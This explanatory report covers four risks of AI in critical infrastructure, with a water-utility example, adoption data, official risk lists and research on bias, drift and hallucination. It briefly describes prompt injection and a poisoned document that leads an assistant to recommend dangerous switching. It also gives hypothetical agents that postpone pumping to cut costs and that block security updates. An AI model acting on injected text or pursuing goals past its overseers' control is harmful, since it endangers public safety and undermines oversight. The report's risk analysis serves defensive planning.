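# Four general risks of AI in critical infrastructure: biased training data, hallucinations, loss of human control and a larger attack surface

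## Critical infrastructure, the AI used in it, and the four risks

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, security or the economy. It includes energy, water, transport, health care and communications. An operator is the organisation that runs such a system, such as a national grid company or a town's waterworks. *SoK*, a review of research on AI security in this field (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), adds working conditions to the usual definition: old equipment that newer systems must fit around, complex dependencies on other systems, and little tolerance for failure.

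Operators control their physical equipment through operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Unlike ordinary office computing, OT acts directly on physical equipment, so a wrong command to a dosing pump can put too much chlorine into drinking water. *Mitigating AI Risk*, guidelines that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued in 2024, concentrates on safety and security for this reason. It takes its definition of safety from the US standards institute NIST, which calls a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment.

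Continuous supply matters almost as much, and often safety depends on it. An office can switch off a faulty program and wait for a repair, but a water utility has to keep up the pressure in its pipes while engineers look for the fault. It also has few quiet hours to test a replacement. These conditions change what error rate is acceptable. A model that is right 99 times in 100 would do well at sorting customers' emails, but if it chose a pump setting every fifteen minutes, it would get about one of its 96 daily choices wrong.

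### Where AI sits in a facility

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, have published joint guidance on AI in OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) arranges the uses of AI by the Purdue model, a widely accepted scheme that sorts an industrial site's devices and networks into levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process up to the offices. An imaginary water utility shows how the levels work. It takes water from a river, treats it and pumps it into storage tanks for a town of 200,000 people.

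Level 0 consists of field devices, such as flow meters, pressure sensors and the motors that turn valves. Models at higher levels learn from these devices' readings. Level 1 consists of local controllers, small industrial computers that start a pump when a tank runs low. Some modern controllers also run a lightweight, pre-trained predictive model, which could flag an unusual pressure pattern at a pumping station and help keep the station in a known safe state.

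Control-room staff work at level 2, where supervisory software shows them a whole process, such as the filtration line. A model here can analyse the incoming data for early signs of motor wear and alert the staff. Level 3 covers the entire site. It includes the historian, a database with years of readings that a model can use to predict which pumps will need maintenance and when. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where the utility plans work, buys parts and answers customers. AI systems that write text or do office tasks belong mostly to these top levels, though they may use data exported from the levels below.

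The level at which a model runs affects how quickly its mistakes can do damage. A faulty model in a level 1 controller may act on a pump within moments, while a faulty report at level 4 normally has to pass through a person, or some connection back to the lower levels, before it can affect the pump. This protection depends on keeping the levels separate, and operators who use AI have a reason to loosen that separation, because models work better with more data from more places.

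### Predictive models, language models and agents

Operators automated their plants long before they used machine learning. A conventional controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote, and the same reading always leads to the same action. Machine learning replaces the written rule with a pattern that a program extracts from data.

A predictive model is a machine-learning model that estimates a quantity or a class from data, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a pump fails. Predictive models are the established kind of AI in critical infrastructure. One use, scanning security logs for anomalies, dates back to the 1990s, according to *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report of a workshop with government, industry and five infrastructure sectors. Predictive models go wrong mainly because of their data. Either the training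 data were unrepresentative from the start, or the model drifts, meaning it loses accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The characteristic fault of LLMs is hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements or data. LLMs are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

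An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, without a person directing each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes the usual design as an LLM connected to tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning routine. Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task. An agent has the weaknesses of its LLM and can also act on the LLM's errors, for example by issuing a work order based on a false statement. Loss of human control is mainly a risk of agents.

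These pairings are not exclusive. The text used to train an LLM can be as unrepresentative as a set of pump readings. A predictive model that adjusts control settings directly, without human intervention, can also act faster than the people in charge of it can respond. CISA urges caution with any such "active" system because problems can escalate before staff notice them. All three kinds of AI give attackers a new target.

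It is hard to establish how far LLMs and agents have moved into OT. Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in OT among the reported uses they examined in 2024, and attributed this partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment. At the end of 2025, CISA still described LLMs as typically used in the business levels. Five months later, ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but gave no count. The safest general description is therefore still that predictive models are used near the equipment and language models in the office, though that boundary is probably moving.

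### How many operators use AI

The best figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which surveys enterprises with at least ten employees. It defines AI broadly and counts any enterprise that conducts its business using technologies ranging from text mining and speech recognition to machine learning, as CDE Almería's *8% of EU enterprises used AI technologies in 2023* explains. In 2025, 19.95% of enterprises across the whole economy used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

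Utilities are well above that average. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, an article on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, puts AI use among electricity and utilities companies at 34% in 2025. It lists transport and storage among the sectors with much lower use, generally below 12%. For 2021, Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* put electricity, gas, steam, air conditioning and water supply together at 9%. If the two groupings cover the same companies, which seems likely from their labels but is not certain, use nearly quadrupled in four years.

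In the 34%, a company that runs a text-mining tool over customer complaints counts the same as one that lets a model set its pumps. Text mining is the most common single use across all sectors, at around 12% of companies. The figure is therefore good evidence that about a third of these companies use AI, but not of how often they use it with physical equipment.

American data on water are more limited. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) reports that 12 utilities (24%) in a simple random sample of 49 large US water utilities had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial models. Because the sample is small, the true share could be about twelve percentage points higher or lower. A newer and much larger survey by the American Water Works Association (AWWA) asked about attitudes. It collected 2,171 responses from water professionals in September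 and October 2025, according to WaterFM's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*. Participation was voluntary, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from water utilities. AWWA reports that 56% of respondents expected at least some positive impact from generative AI, and 49% said they had no policy to govern the use of AI. People who volunteer for a survey may not be typical of their profession, but even as a rough figure, the share without a policy is striking given how many expected benefits.

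Surveys of this kind probably miss some uses of AI. Vendors now sell OT devices with AI already built in, and an operator may not think of a new controller as an AI purchase. Employees also use public chatbots without approval or record, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI. In infrastructure, this can extend to troubleshooting and incident analysis. Crichton and colleagues add that government reports on the subject often don't specify the type of AI, or whether a use is already running, planned or only possible.

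### The four risks

Biased training data differ systematically from the conditions or people the model will be applied to. Suppose the imaginary utility's demand model was trained on data from ten mild summers. In the first severe heatwave, it forecasts too little demand, and the utility enters the hottest afternoon of the year with half-empty tanks, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

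A hallucination is a plausible but false statement or piece of data that a generative model produces. For example, a technician might ask a utility's LLM assistant for the maximum chlorine dose after a filter change and get a precise figure, in the right unit, that appears in no manual.

Loss of human control means that the people responsible for an AI system cannot foresee, stop or reverse its actions in time to prevent harm. For example, the utility tells an agent to cut the electricity bill, and the agent postpones pumping night after night to wait for cheaper power. By the time the staff notice, the remaining water will run out before the tanks can be refilled, even if they switch the agent off.

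The fourth risk is a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which an attacker can try to enter or influence a system. To run its demand model, the utility opens a permanent connection between its historian and the vendor's cloud service. An attacker who breaks into the vendor has a possible route to the utility, and one who can alter the readings in transit may be able to change the model's forecasts without entering the utility.

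The four risks are general because they come from the technology and appear wherever operators use it. Unrepresentative data causes errors in a model of electricity load or hospital admissions in the same way as in the water demand model. Evidence about how a risk arises in one sector is therefore useful in others, but evidence about how much danger it poses is less transferable. DHS calls AI risks to critical infrastructure "highly contextual" and asks operators to consider their own circumstances. For example, a town with two days of water in its tanks has time to correct a bad forecast, whereas a grid has to balance supply and demand from moment to moment. Crichton and colleagues also point out that many specialised uses, such as fraud detection in banks or demand forecasting in energy, overlap little between sectors, which makes a single procedure for managing risk hard to apply.

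All four risks arise only if the operator uses AI, but attackers can also use AI against a utility that has none. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a factsheet from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), gives phishing as an example. Generative AI can write convincing personal messages to a utility's employees and automate sending them. It can also help with reconnaissance and writing malware. Crichton and colleagues report that participants in the workshop had the same concerns, but caution that AI alone does not necessarily make the threat new, since capable attackers already target these systems.

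The four risks come from the operator's own AI and differ from the threat of attackers using AI. An operator that removed all of its AI would no longer risk a hallucinated chlorine dose, but it would still receive phishing emails written with an attacker's AI. Better email filtering and staff training help against those attacks, whereas managing the four risks means deciding which AI to install, what to connect it to and how much authority to give it. Some incidents will involve both problems, for instance when an attacker uses one AI system to find a weakness in another. This report covers them in so far as the attacker gets in through the operator's own AI.

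### How official lists divide the risks

Governments have published several lists of AI risks for infrastructure, but none uses these four headings. In 2024, DHS used three categories, which Security Affairs gives as "Attacks Using AI", "Attacks Targeting AI Systems" and "Failures in AI Design and Implementation". The Australian factsheet, published a year later, uses the same categories but calls the third "Reliability of AI". In December 2025, CISA and its partners named ten risks for operational technology: cybersecurity, data quality, model drift, lack of explainability, cognitive load on staff together with unnecessary downtime, regulatory compliance, dependency on AI, interoperability, complexity, and reliability. The May 2026 guidance on AI agents has five groups of risks: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

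| Risk | DHS, 2024 | CISA, December 2025 | ASD's ACSC, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Failures in design and implementation | Data quality; model drift | No group of its own; bias appears under behaviour and structure |
| Hallucinations | Failures in design and implementation | Reliability | Accountability; also structure, where agents pass errors on |
| Loss of human control | Failures in design and implementation | Reliability, where AI makes critical decisions independently | Behaviour; privilege; accountability |
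| Larger attack surface | Attacks targeting AI systems | Cybersecurity | Privilege; design and configuration; behaviour; structure |

The agencies made some of these placements themselves. CISC, for instance, lists hallucination under reliability and mentions the growing attack surface under attacks on AI. None of the lists has a separate entry for loss of human control, so its row is based on an interpretation of what the agencies describe under other names. The closest match is in the agent guidance, which discusses, under behaviour, agents that reach a goal by a shortcut nobody intended. For example, an agent tasked with keeping a system running without interruption might block security updates.

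The lists differ because each sorts risks by a different principle. DHS sorts first by whether somebody meant harm, so it puts bad data in two categories. A demand model that forecasts wrongly because it learned from mild summers is a design failure, but the same wrong forecasts belong under attacks if an intruder corrupted the model's data. That division helps an investigator, but control-room staff with a bad forecast usually cannot tell which case they have. CISA's ten risks are closer to what an engineer would record in a fault log. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort by the part of an agent system where the weakness lies. Their guidance covers agents in IT environments and refers readers to the CISA guidance for OT.

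Hallucination shows the effect of these choices. CISA treats it as a reliability problem, because staff may act on false information and damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. ASD's ACSC treats it as an accountability problem. Even an agent with access to documents and tools may answer from what its LLM learned in training, and the output often gives no sign of this, so nobody can trace where a false statement came from. Both descriptions are right, and an operator who read only one of the documents would probably protect itself against only one of these problems.

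Thapa and colleagues object to such lists in general. They describe a hypothetical grid company whose AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends a dangerous switching action, an employee under time pressure accepts it, and other tools then reuse the wrong information. Under one classification, parts of this event would count as prompt injection, data poisoning (deliberately corrupting the data a model learns from) or deception of staff. Another would divide the event among stages of the system's life. Neither explains how a single altered document put stress on neighbouring systems. The objection also applies to the list of four risks, because it covers how trouble starts, while what happens afterwards depends on the facility and its connections.

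The official lists also contain risks that the four headings leave out. On CISA's list, cybersecurity, data quality, drift and reliability have clear counterparts among the four, but the other six entries do not. Two of those six matter most for what follows. Poor explainability means that people cannot work out why a model produced a given output, so errors are harder to diagnose and recovery takes longer. Dependency on AI means that staff may miss a danger because the AI missed it, and over time may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. Both make the four risks worse, though neither normally starts an accident. An engineer who cannot tell how the demand model produces its outputs will take longer to find the mild summers in its data, and a shift that has never balanced the tanks manually has no fallback when someone switches the model off.

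Cognitive load is different because it can cause harm directly. A model that raises too many false alarms may lead staff to shut down a healthy plant or ignore a real alarm, even when there is no bias, hallucination, runaway agent or attacker. Complexity is also a partial exception, because almost any addition of AI brings it and it affects all the other risks. Interoperability and regulatory compliance are more familiar problems. Old equipment and new software may not share a data format, and regulators may require a record of decisions that an AI system cannot easily supply.

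## How biased training data produces wrong decisions

A predictive model affects a plant through several steps. A sensor takes a reading or an employee writes a record. Somebody attaches a label, the answer the model must learn to predict, such as "this pump failed within 30 days". A program then looks for a pattern that links the readings to the labels, and the finished model produces a score for each new case. A person or a controller turns the score into an action, such as sending a repair crew. An error in an early step can lead to the wrong action. Testing often fails to catch it because developers usually test a model on data from the same sensors, with the same kind of labels.

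### Where bias enters

Some places and equipment are missing from the data. If the imaginary water utility has most of its pressure sensors in the newer districts, its leak model has little information about the old town, where the pipes are probably worse. Electricity forecasters face the same problem with weather data. *Interpretable Load Forecasting via Representation Learning of Geo-distributed Meteorological Factors* (2025) covers a city during prolonged heat in the summer of 2023. Forecasts that used the weather at one location, or at a few representative ones, underestimated the rising load. A method that used weather from many locations underestimated it by less.

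Sensors can also give wrong readings. In pressure data, a gauge whose readings slowly drift can look like a leak, as can a surge in demand or a wrongly set valve, according to *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If an engineer labels the drift as a leak, the model learns to mistake a faulty gauge for a leaking pipe. Some sensor errors mainly affect one group of people. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* reports that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen, can systematically misjudge the condition of patients with darker skin. Collecting more readings from the same devices would not correct this error.

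The labels in the training data may record something other than what the model is meant to predict. A utility rarely knows when a pump began to fail, so it might use the date of the repair order instead. That date also depends on staffing, budgets and how many customers complained. A model trained on these dates predicts repair orders, possibly very well, but the utility believes the model predicts failures.

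Even correct records can be out of date. CISA gives changes to a production process as one cause. If the utility replaces its filters, for example, the old link between pressure and clogging disappears. Operators of well-run infrastructure also replace worn parts before they break, so a model has thousands of records of normal operation but only a handful of failures to learn from. CISA warns that rare situations in which a wrong output could be dangerous are hard to capture in industrial data. Research has concentrated on an easier problem. According to *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026), most work on transferring a model from one set of machines to another tries to identify the type of fault, and few papers try to predict a failure with limited data from the new machines.

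An attacker can also produce such distortions on purpose, through data poisoning.

### How a good average hides a bad result

Suppose a vendor tests a failure-detection model on 100 recorded pump failures, 90 in type A pumps and 10 in type B pumps. The model detects 81 of the type A failures (90%) and 3 of the type B failures (30%). The vendor truthfully advertises an overall detection rate of 84%, but a utility that owns only type B pumps will get a rate of 30%.

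The advertised figure is a weighted average. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of failures that occur under each condition, and d₁, d₂ and so on are the detection rates under those conditions, the overall rate is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, where the shares add up to 1.

For the vendor's test, this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. A buyer should use its own shares. If half its failures occur in each type of pump, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The conditions could also be districts, seasons, hospitals or kinds of weather, and the formula also works for average error.

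The formula also shows why a vendor may not fix the poor detection in type B pumps. Raising detection in type A pumps from 90% to 95% increases the advertised figure to 88.5%. Doubling detection in type B pumps, from 30% to 60%, increases it only to 87%, even though that improvement is worth far more to the utility in the example.

The 30% detection rate for type B pumps is based on only three catches out of ten. A standard 95% confidence interval for such a small sample runs from about 7% to 65%, so the model's true detection rate on type B is very uncertain. The calculation also assumes that type B pumps fail in the same way everywhere. If the buyer's pumps move sandy water and the vendor's test pumps moved clean water, the detection rate changes, and recalculating from the old results will not predict the new rate.

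Real models show the same unevenness. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) tested a model that detects faults in bearings, the parts that let the shaft of a pump or turbine turn smoothly. On recordings from the University of Ottawa, they set the model to catch 90% of each type of fault and counted the false alarms. The false-alarm rate was between 6.5% and 9.1% for three fault types, but 46.3% for damage to the cage, which holds the rolling parts in place. An average over all four would make the model look usable for detecting cage damage, even though it is nearly useless for that.

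### When statistical bias becomes unfair treatment

People use the word "bias" for both statistical bias, which is a systematic gap between a model's estimates and the truth, and unfair treatment, which means that some people get worse service than others without a good reason. Either can occur without the other. A demand model that forecasts 5% too low in every district is statistically biased without disadvantaging any one district. A model can also be accurate but unfair if what it predicts is a poor guide to who needs help.

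The first can cause the second when an operator uses a model to allocate scarce resources. Suppose the utility's northern and southern districts each have 50 hidden leaks. The model finds 40 in the north, which has many sensors, but only 20 in the south, which has few. If the utility sends crews in proportion to the leaks found, the north gets two-thirds of the repairs even though the need is equal. If the south is also the poorer part of town, poorer households get the worse water supply, even though the model doesn't use income data. The crews' findings may then enter the next round of training data and strengthen the imbalance.

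*Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* sets out the main measures researchers have proposed to detect such effects. "Equal opportunity" requires the model to find the same share of true cases in each group, so a model that finds 80% in one group and 40% in another fails. "Demographic parity" requires it to flag the same share of each group. That would be the wrong test if the south really had twice as many leaks, because flagging equal shares would leave it short of repairs. The choice of measure therefore depends on what the operator is distributing and how much harm each kind of error causes.

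The best-known real case comes from American health care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that identified patients for additional care. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they used data from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm used past health spending as a proxy for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, it gave Black patients scores that were too low. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

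*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. An audit that compared its predictions with its labels would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in choosing cost as the label. A utility that measured the condition of its pipes by past repair spending would make the same mistake, and pipes in neighbourhoods it had neglected for years would appear to be in good condition.

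The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, and its authors later developed a fairer and more accurate version of that algorithm, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. Seven years later, the study is still good evidence of how a proxy label does harm, but it can't show how common the problem is in hospital software today.

### Model drift and the spring of 2020

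Model drift is the same mismatch growing over time. The model keeps the shares in the formula at their training-period values while the real shares change, and the detection rates or errors under each condition may change too. This normally takes months or years, as households buy heat pumps or a factory closes. In spring 2020, COVID-19 lockdowns caused it within days.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured the effect in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They worked at the French electricity company EDF, whose main forecasting tool is a generalised additive model, a statistical model that adds up separate effects such as temperature, time of year and recent load. They trained one on data from January 2012 to August 2019 and compared it with versions that kept adjusting to new data. The table gives the average error as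 a percentage of actual demand.

| Model | 1 September 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April 2020 | 16 April – 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Updated after each observation | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Updated, with the date of the lockdown built in | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |

The standard model's error more than tripled, and experts had to correct the forecasts. The model kept predicting too much demand because its training data came from ordinary working weeks, while demand on every day had come to resemble a Saturday's. These figures probably understate the errors a control room would have faced, since the researchers used measured temperatures and a control room would have had only predicted ones.

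The Italian row shows that data borrowed from another country can first improve a forecast and later make it worse. Italy locked down a week before France, so its figures gave an early indication of how French demand would change. On the first two days of the French lockdown, the model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model. Then Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the adjustment introduced a new bias. By the last period, the adjusted model's error was almost twice that of the standard model.

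Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compared operators' published day-ahead forecasts for April 2019 and April 2020. In California, over-forecasting rose from 1.28% to 5.39%. Germany's forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, which is a smaller error. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors in New York and Florida after the stay-at-home orders, though New York's forecasts soon recovered. It also found a smaller mean error in California in 2020 than in 2019. The two papers used different measures and periods, so the Californian figure alone is weak evidence.

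*Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) concluded that forecast errors in US electricity markets stayed within a tolerable range, and that forecasts appeared more accurate in July 2020 than a year earlier. Drift in 2020 was sometimes large, but the operators coped. They had some advantages that operators of other infrastructure may lack. Everyone knew that conditions had changed, and operators could see the size of each error almost at once from actual demand.

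### Tests on new equipment, networks and weather

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how current models behave outside their training data. They measure different things, so their numbers should not be ranked against each other.

Vieira and colleagues trained a neural network on vibration recordings from Paderborn University, then tested the same network on different sets of recordings. Their score is the chance that the model ranks a random faulty case above a random case without the fault, so 50% is no better than guessing. The network scored 98.6% on new recordings of the same bearings under the same operating conditions, 86.9% on the same bearings under an operating condition that was not in the training data, and 54.3% on bearings that were not in the training data. Much of what the network had learned was apparently how to recognise individual bearings, which does not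 help a maintenance department because it replaces worn bearings with new ones.

The size of the fall depends on the data. When the researchers first processed the signal to bring out patterns typical of faults, the score on new Paderborn bearings rose to 77%. On the more varied Ottawa recordings, the best version reached 90% on new bearings. But most published results don't show any fall. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. None reported keeping the test bearings separate, and nearly all claimed accuracies above 97%. At least one newer paper, *FreqCondNorm* (2026), uses the stricter split.

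*Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) tested predictions of remaining life in three transfer scenarios. Similarity between old and new equipment also mattered here. The models that used engineered features followed the true values closely when the new compressor had the same type of position as a training unit and a similar total lifespan. The paper treats this as the best its method can achieve under favourable conditions.

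Results were worse for leak detection. Mu and colleagues tested their system on L-Town, a public benchmark made by others, which simulates a network with 782 nodes, 33 pressure sensors and 33 pipe leaks over two years. The parameters of the system's network model differed by up to 10% from those used to generate the data, much as a utility's plans differ from its actual pipes. When the system had to name a zone for every leak, it named the right one for 5 of the 33.

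They then took 194 audited repairs from a Chinese utility, "City D", and simulated the pressure signal each leak would have caused at its real location. A method that had to choose one of the 15 districts every time would have sent the diggers to the right one in 12% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing.

The training data is only partly to blame, because pressure gauges could not have detected most of the leaks in City D. The typical leak there changed the pressure by about 2 millimetres of water, while the assumed measurement noise was 150 millimetres. Even with a gauge at each of the 541 junctions, only 5 of the 194 leaks would have stood out above the noise at the best-placed gauge.

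Extreme weather seems to be a smaller problem for demand forecasts, at least in Texas. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) trained a model on hourly demand from 2018 to 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on 2024 and 2025. Its average error was 1.18% overall and 2.07% on 142 extreme events, which the researchers identified by how far load departed from what was typical for the surrounding month. The error on extreme events was noticeably higher, by about three-quarters, but still small.

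However, this test was fairly easy. The model forecast only the next hour, and its training data included Winter Storm Uri, the severe freeze of February 2021. The test therefore measured how well the model handles new dates with familiar kinds of weather in a familiar region. Abubakkar and colleagues leave other US grid regions to future work.

### What the remedies can repair

Local validation means testing a model on the operator's own records before relying on it. It is the most direct answer to the pump example, because it tests the model on the buyer's mix of pumps instead of the vendor's. But it only measures the model's performance and doesn't improve it. It also requires enough recorded failures, and a utility with only ten will get the same wide interval as the vendor did for type B. It also can't expose a bad label if the local records use the same one. For example, a hospital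 that checked the algorithm in the Obermeyer study against its own spending data would have been falsely reassured.

If the label is the problem, the operator has to find a better one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares candidate labels, such as total costs and active chronic conditions, on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. The method helps the operator choose among recorded outcomes, but it can't provide a measure of need that nobody has recorded.

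Reweighting makes rare cases count for more. In the pump example, developers could count each type B failure nine times during training, so that both types have equal influence. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) uses a more refined version that gives past periods more weight the more closely they resemble the situation to be forecast, so that a few old heatwaves can still influence the forecast despite thousands of normal days. It reports better forecasts at critical times, including in a test with extreme periods and few examples. Reweighting adds no information, though. A model trained on ten failures counted nine times each still learns from only ten failures, including any coincidences in them, and reweighting cannot help with a condition that never occurred in the data.

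Developers can try to fill such gaps with synthetic data from simulations. This is standard practice for leaks, since no utility has thousands of well-documented ones. *Multiple Leak Localization in Water Distribution Networks through Graph Neural Networks* (2026) used 22,000 simulated scenarios for one test network and about 42,000 for a larger one. Every model it tried did worse on the larger network.

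The bigger problem is that a simulation contains its makers' assumptions, and in City D these strongly affected the results. Under the standard simulation settings, Mu and colleagues' system acted on a fifth of events and was right about 82% of the time when it did. But simulated leaks in this network stood out from the noise only at around 10 to 20 litres per second, and every leak in the repair register was below 4 litres per second. With leaks of the real sizes, the system acted on 2.6% of events and was right in three cases out of five. Damage created in a laboratory has a similar weakness. Vieira and colleagues left out artificially damaged bearings because earlier work had found that models trained on them did poorly on naturally worn ones. CISA says operators should guard against dependency on synthetic data.

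Physical constraints penalize a model during training for implausible outputs. Abubakkar and colleagues penalized forecasts that strayed too far from the known curve linking demand to temperature, and forecasts that jumped by more than about 4,800 megawatts in an hour. In the training data, 99.5% of hourly changes stayed within that limit. Together, the two constraints reduced the typical error on extreme events by 14.7%, from 1,861 to 1,587 megawatts. During a cold snap in December 2024, the version without constraints briefly overshot real demand by about 3,100 megawatts.

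This is a solid gain, but both constraints come from past data. If new data centres raise demand at every temperature, the old curve will make forecasts too low. An unprecedented jump in demand would also look like an error. Constraints based on conservation laws, such as that water entering a district must leave it somewhere, should stay accurate longer than a fitted curve.

Drift monitoring compares a model's predictions with what actually happened and raises an alarm when the errors grow. It works better the sooner the outcomes are known. A grid operator knows demand within the hour, but a utility with five pump failures a year may need most of that year to notice that its model has stopped predicting them. Monitoring also misses errors that nobody discovers, such as a leak that the model fails to detect and nobody digs up.

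Automatic updating is also limited, because in the first days of a new situation somebody has to recognise that it is new. In the French data, the model that adapted best was the one whose designers had built in the date of the lockdown, and one version designed for stable conditions barely improved on the standard model in the first month (4.81% against 4.83%). *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested a variable that marked the lockdown weeks in France and Germany, but could set it only in hindsight. *FreqCondNorm* notes that methods for adapting a model to new machinery also need data from that machinery.

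Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that this will always be the case in a crisis, because some events go beyond anything the training data could represent. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the French figures. It is also a reason to let models decline to answer. Mu and colleagues built their leak system to abstain unless the evidence ruled out other explanations. On L-Town, it acted on only four of the 33 leaks and was right about all four, a sample too small to prove much. The drawback is that the operator gets no answer in most cases and still needs people who can work without one.

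In City D, adding measurements of the flow into each district helped more than any change to the model. A leak raises the flow into its district by exactly the amount of water lost, so the researchers simulated five nights of inflow readings alongside the pressure data. With the added readings, they could identify a district for 85 of the 194 leaks, and it was the right one every time. A crew with listening equipment would still have to find the leaking pipe within the district.

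## How hallucinations arise and reach an operating decision

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one of the more likely ones, usually with some randomness. The model then repeats the calculation with the new token included, and no step in this loop checks the text against the real world.

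When the technician asks the imaginary utility's LLM assistant for the maximum chlorine dose after a filter change, the model easily produces "The maximum dose is" and the right unit after the number, because the training data contain countless sentences about doses. The number is harder to get right. If the training data repeat the correct figure often, nearly all the probability falls on it. If the figure appears only in the utility's own manual, which was not in the training data, the probability spreads over several ordinary-looking numbers, and the program still picks one. If it picks 4 milligrams per litre, every later token has to fit a sentence that already contains a 4, so the model may go on to produce a sensible reason for that dose. The false answer reads as well as a true one because grammar and technical style recur millions of times in the training data, whatever the dose.

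### Why training leads to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations follow from the way developers train and grade LLMs. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their proof compares two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort existing statements into valid and false, when half of them are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can do the sorting too, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts a statement as valid if the probability is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The error rates on the two tasks are linked:

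err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible falsehoods. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and the probability those statements have in the training text.

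The model can make two kinds of sorting mistake, and both lead it to generate falsehoods. If a falsehood lands above the cut-off, it has a noticeable probability, so the model will sometimes produce it. If a valid statement lands below the cut-off, a calibrated model must place about as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. The valid statements there can receive only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake concerns only half of the sorting test.

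A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| / |E| is about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 20% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, at least 40 − 0.5 − 1 = 38.5% of its birthday answers will be false. Training tends to keep δ small because, if the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities down would improve its fit to the training text.

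Sorting is hardest for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other examples as it can spelling. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate for such facts after the first stage of training is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Alan Turing similarly used the things seen only once so far to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. Many singletons imply that the data miss many other facts. The exact bound includes a correction that lowers this minimum error rate by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but only 1.5 with a hundred million.

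Many of a utility's technical facts, such as valve settings, equipment numbers and dose limits for a single plant, follow no general pattern and appear in few documents. An LLM is therefore likely to be least reliable on these site-specific details, even if it does well on general water chemistry.

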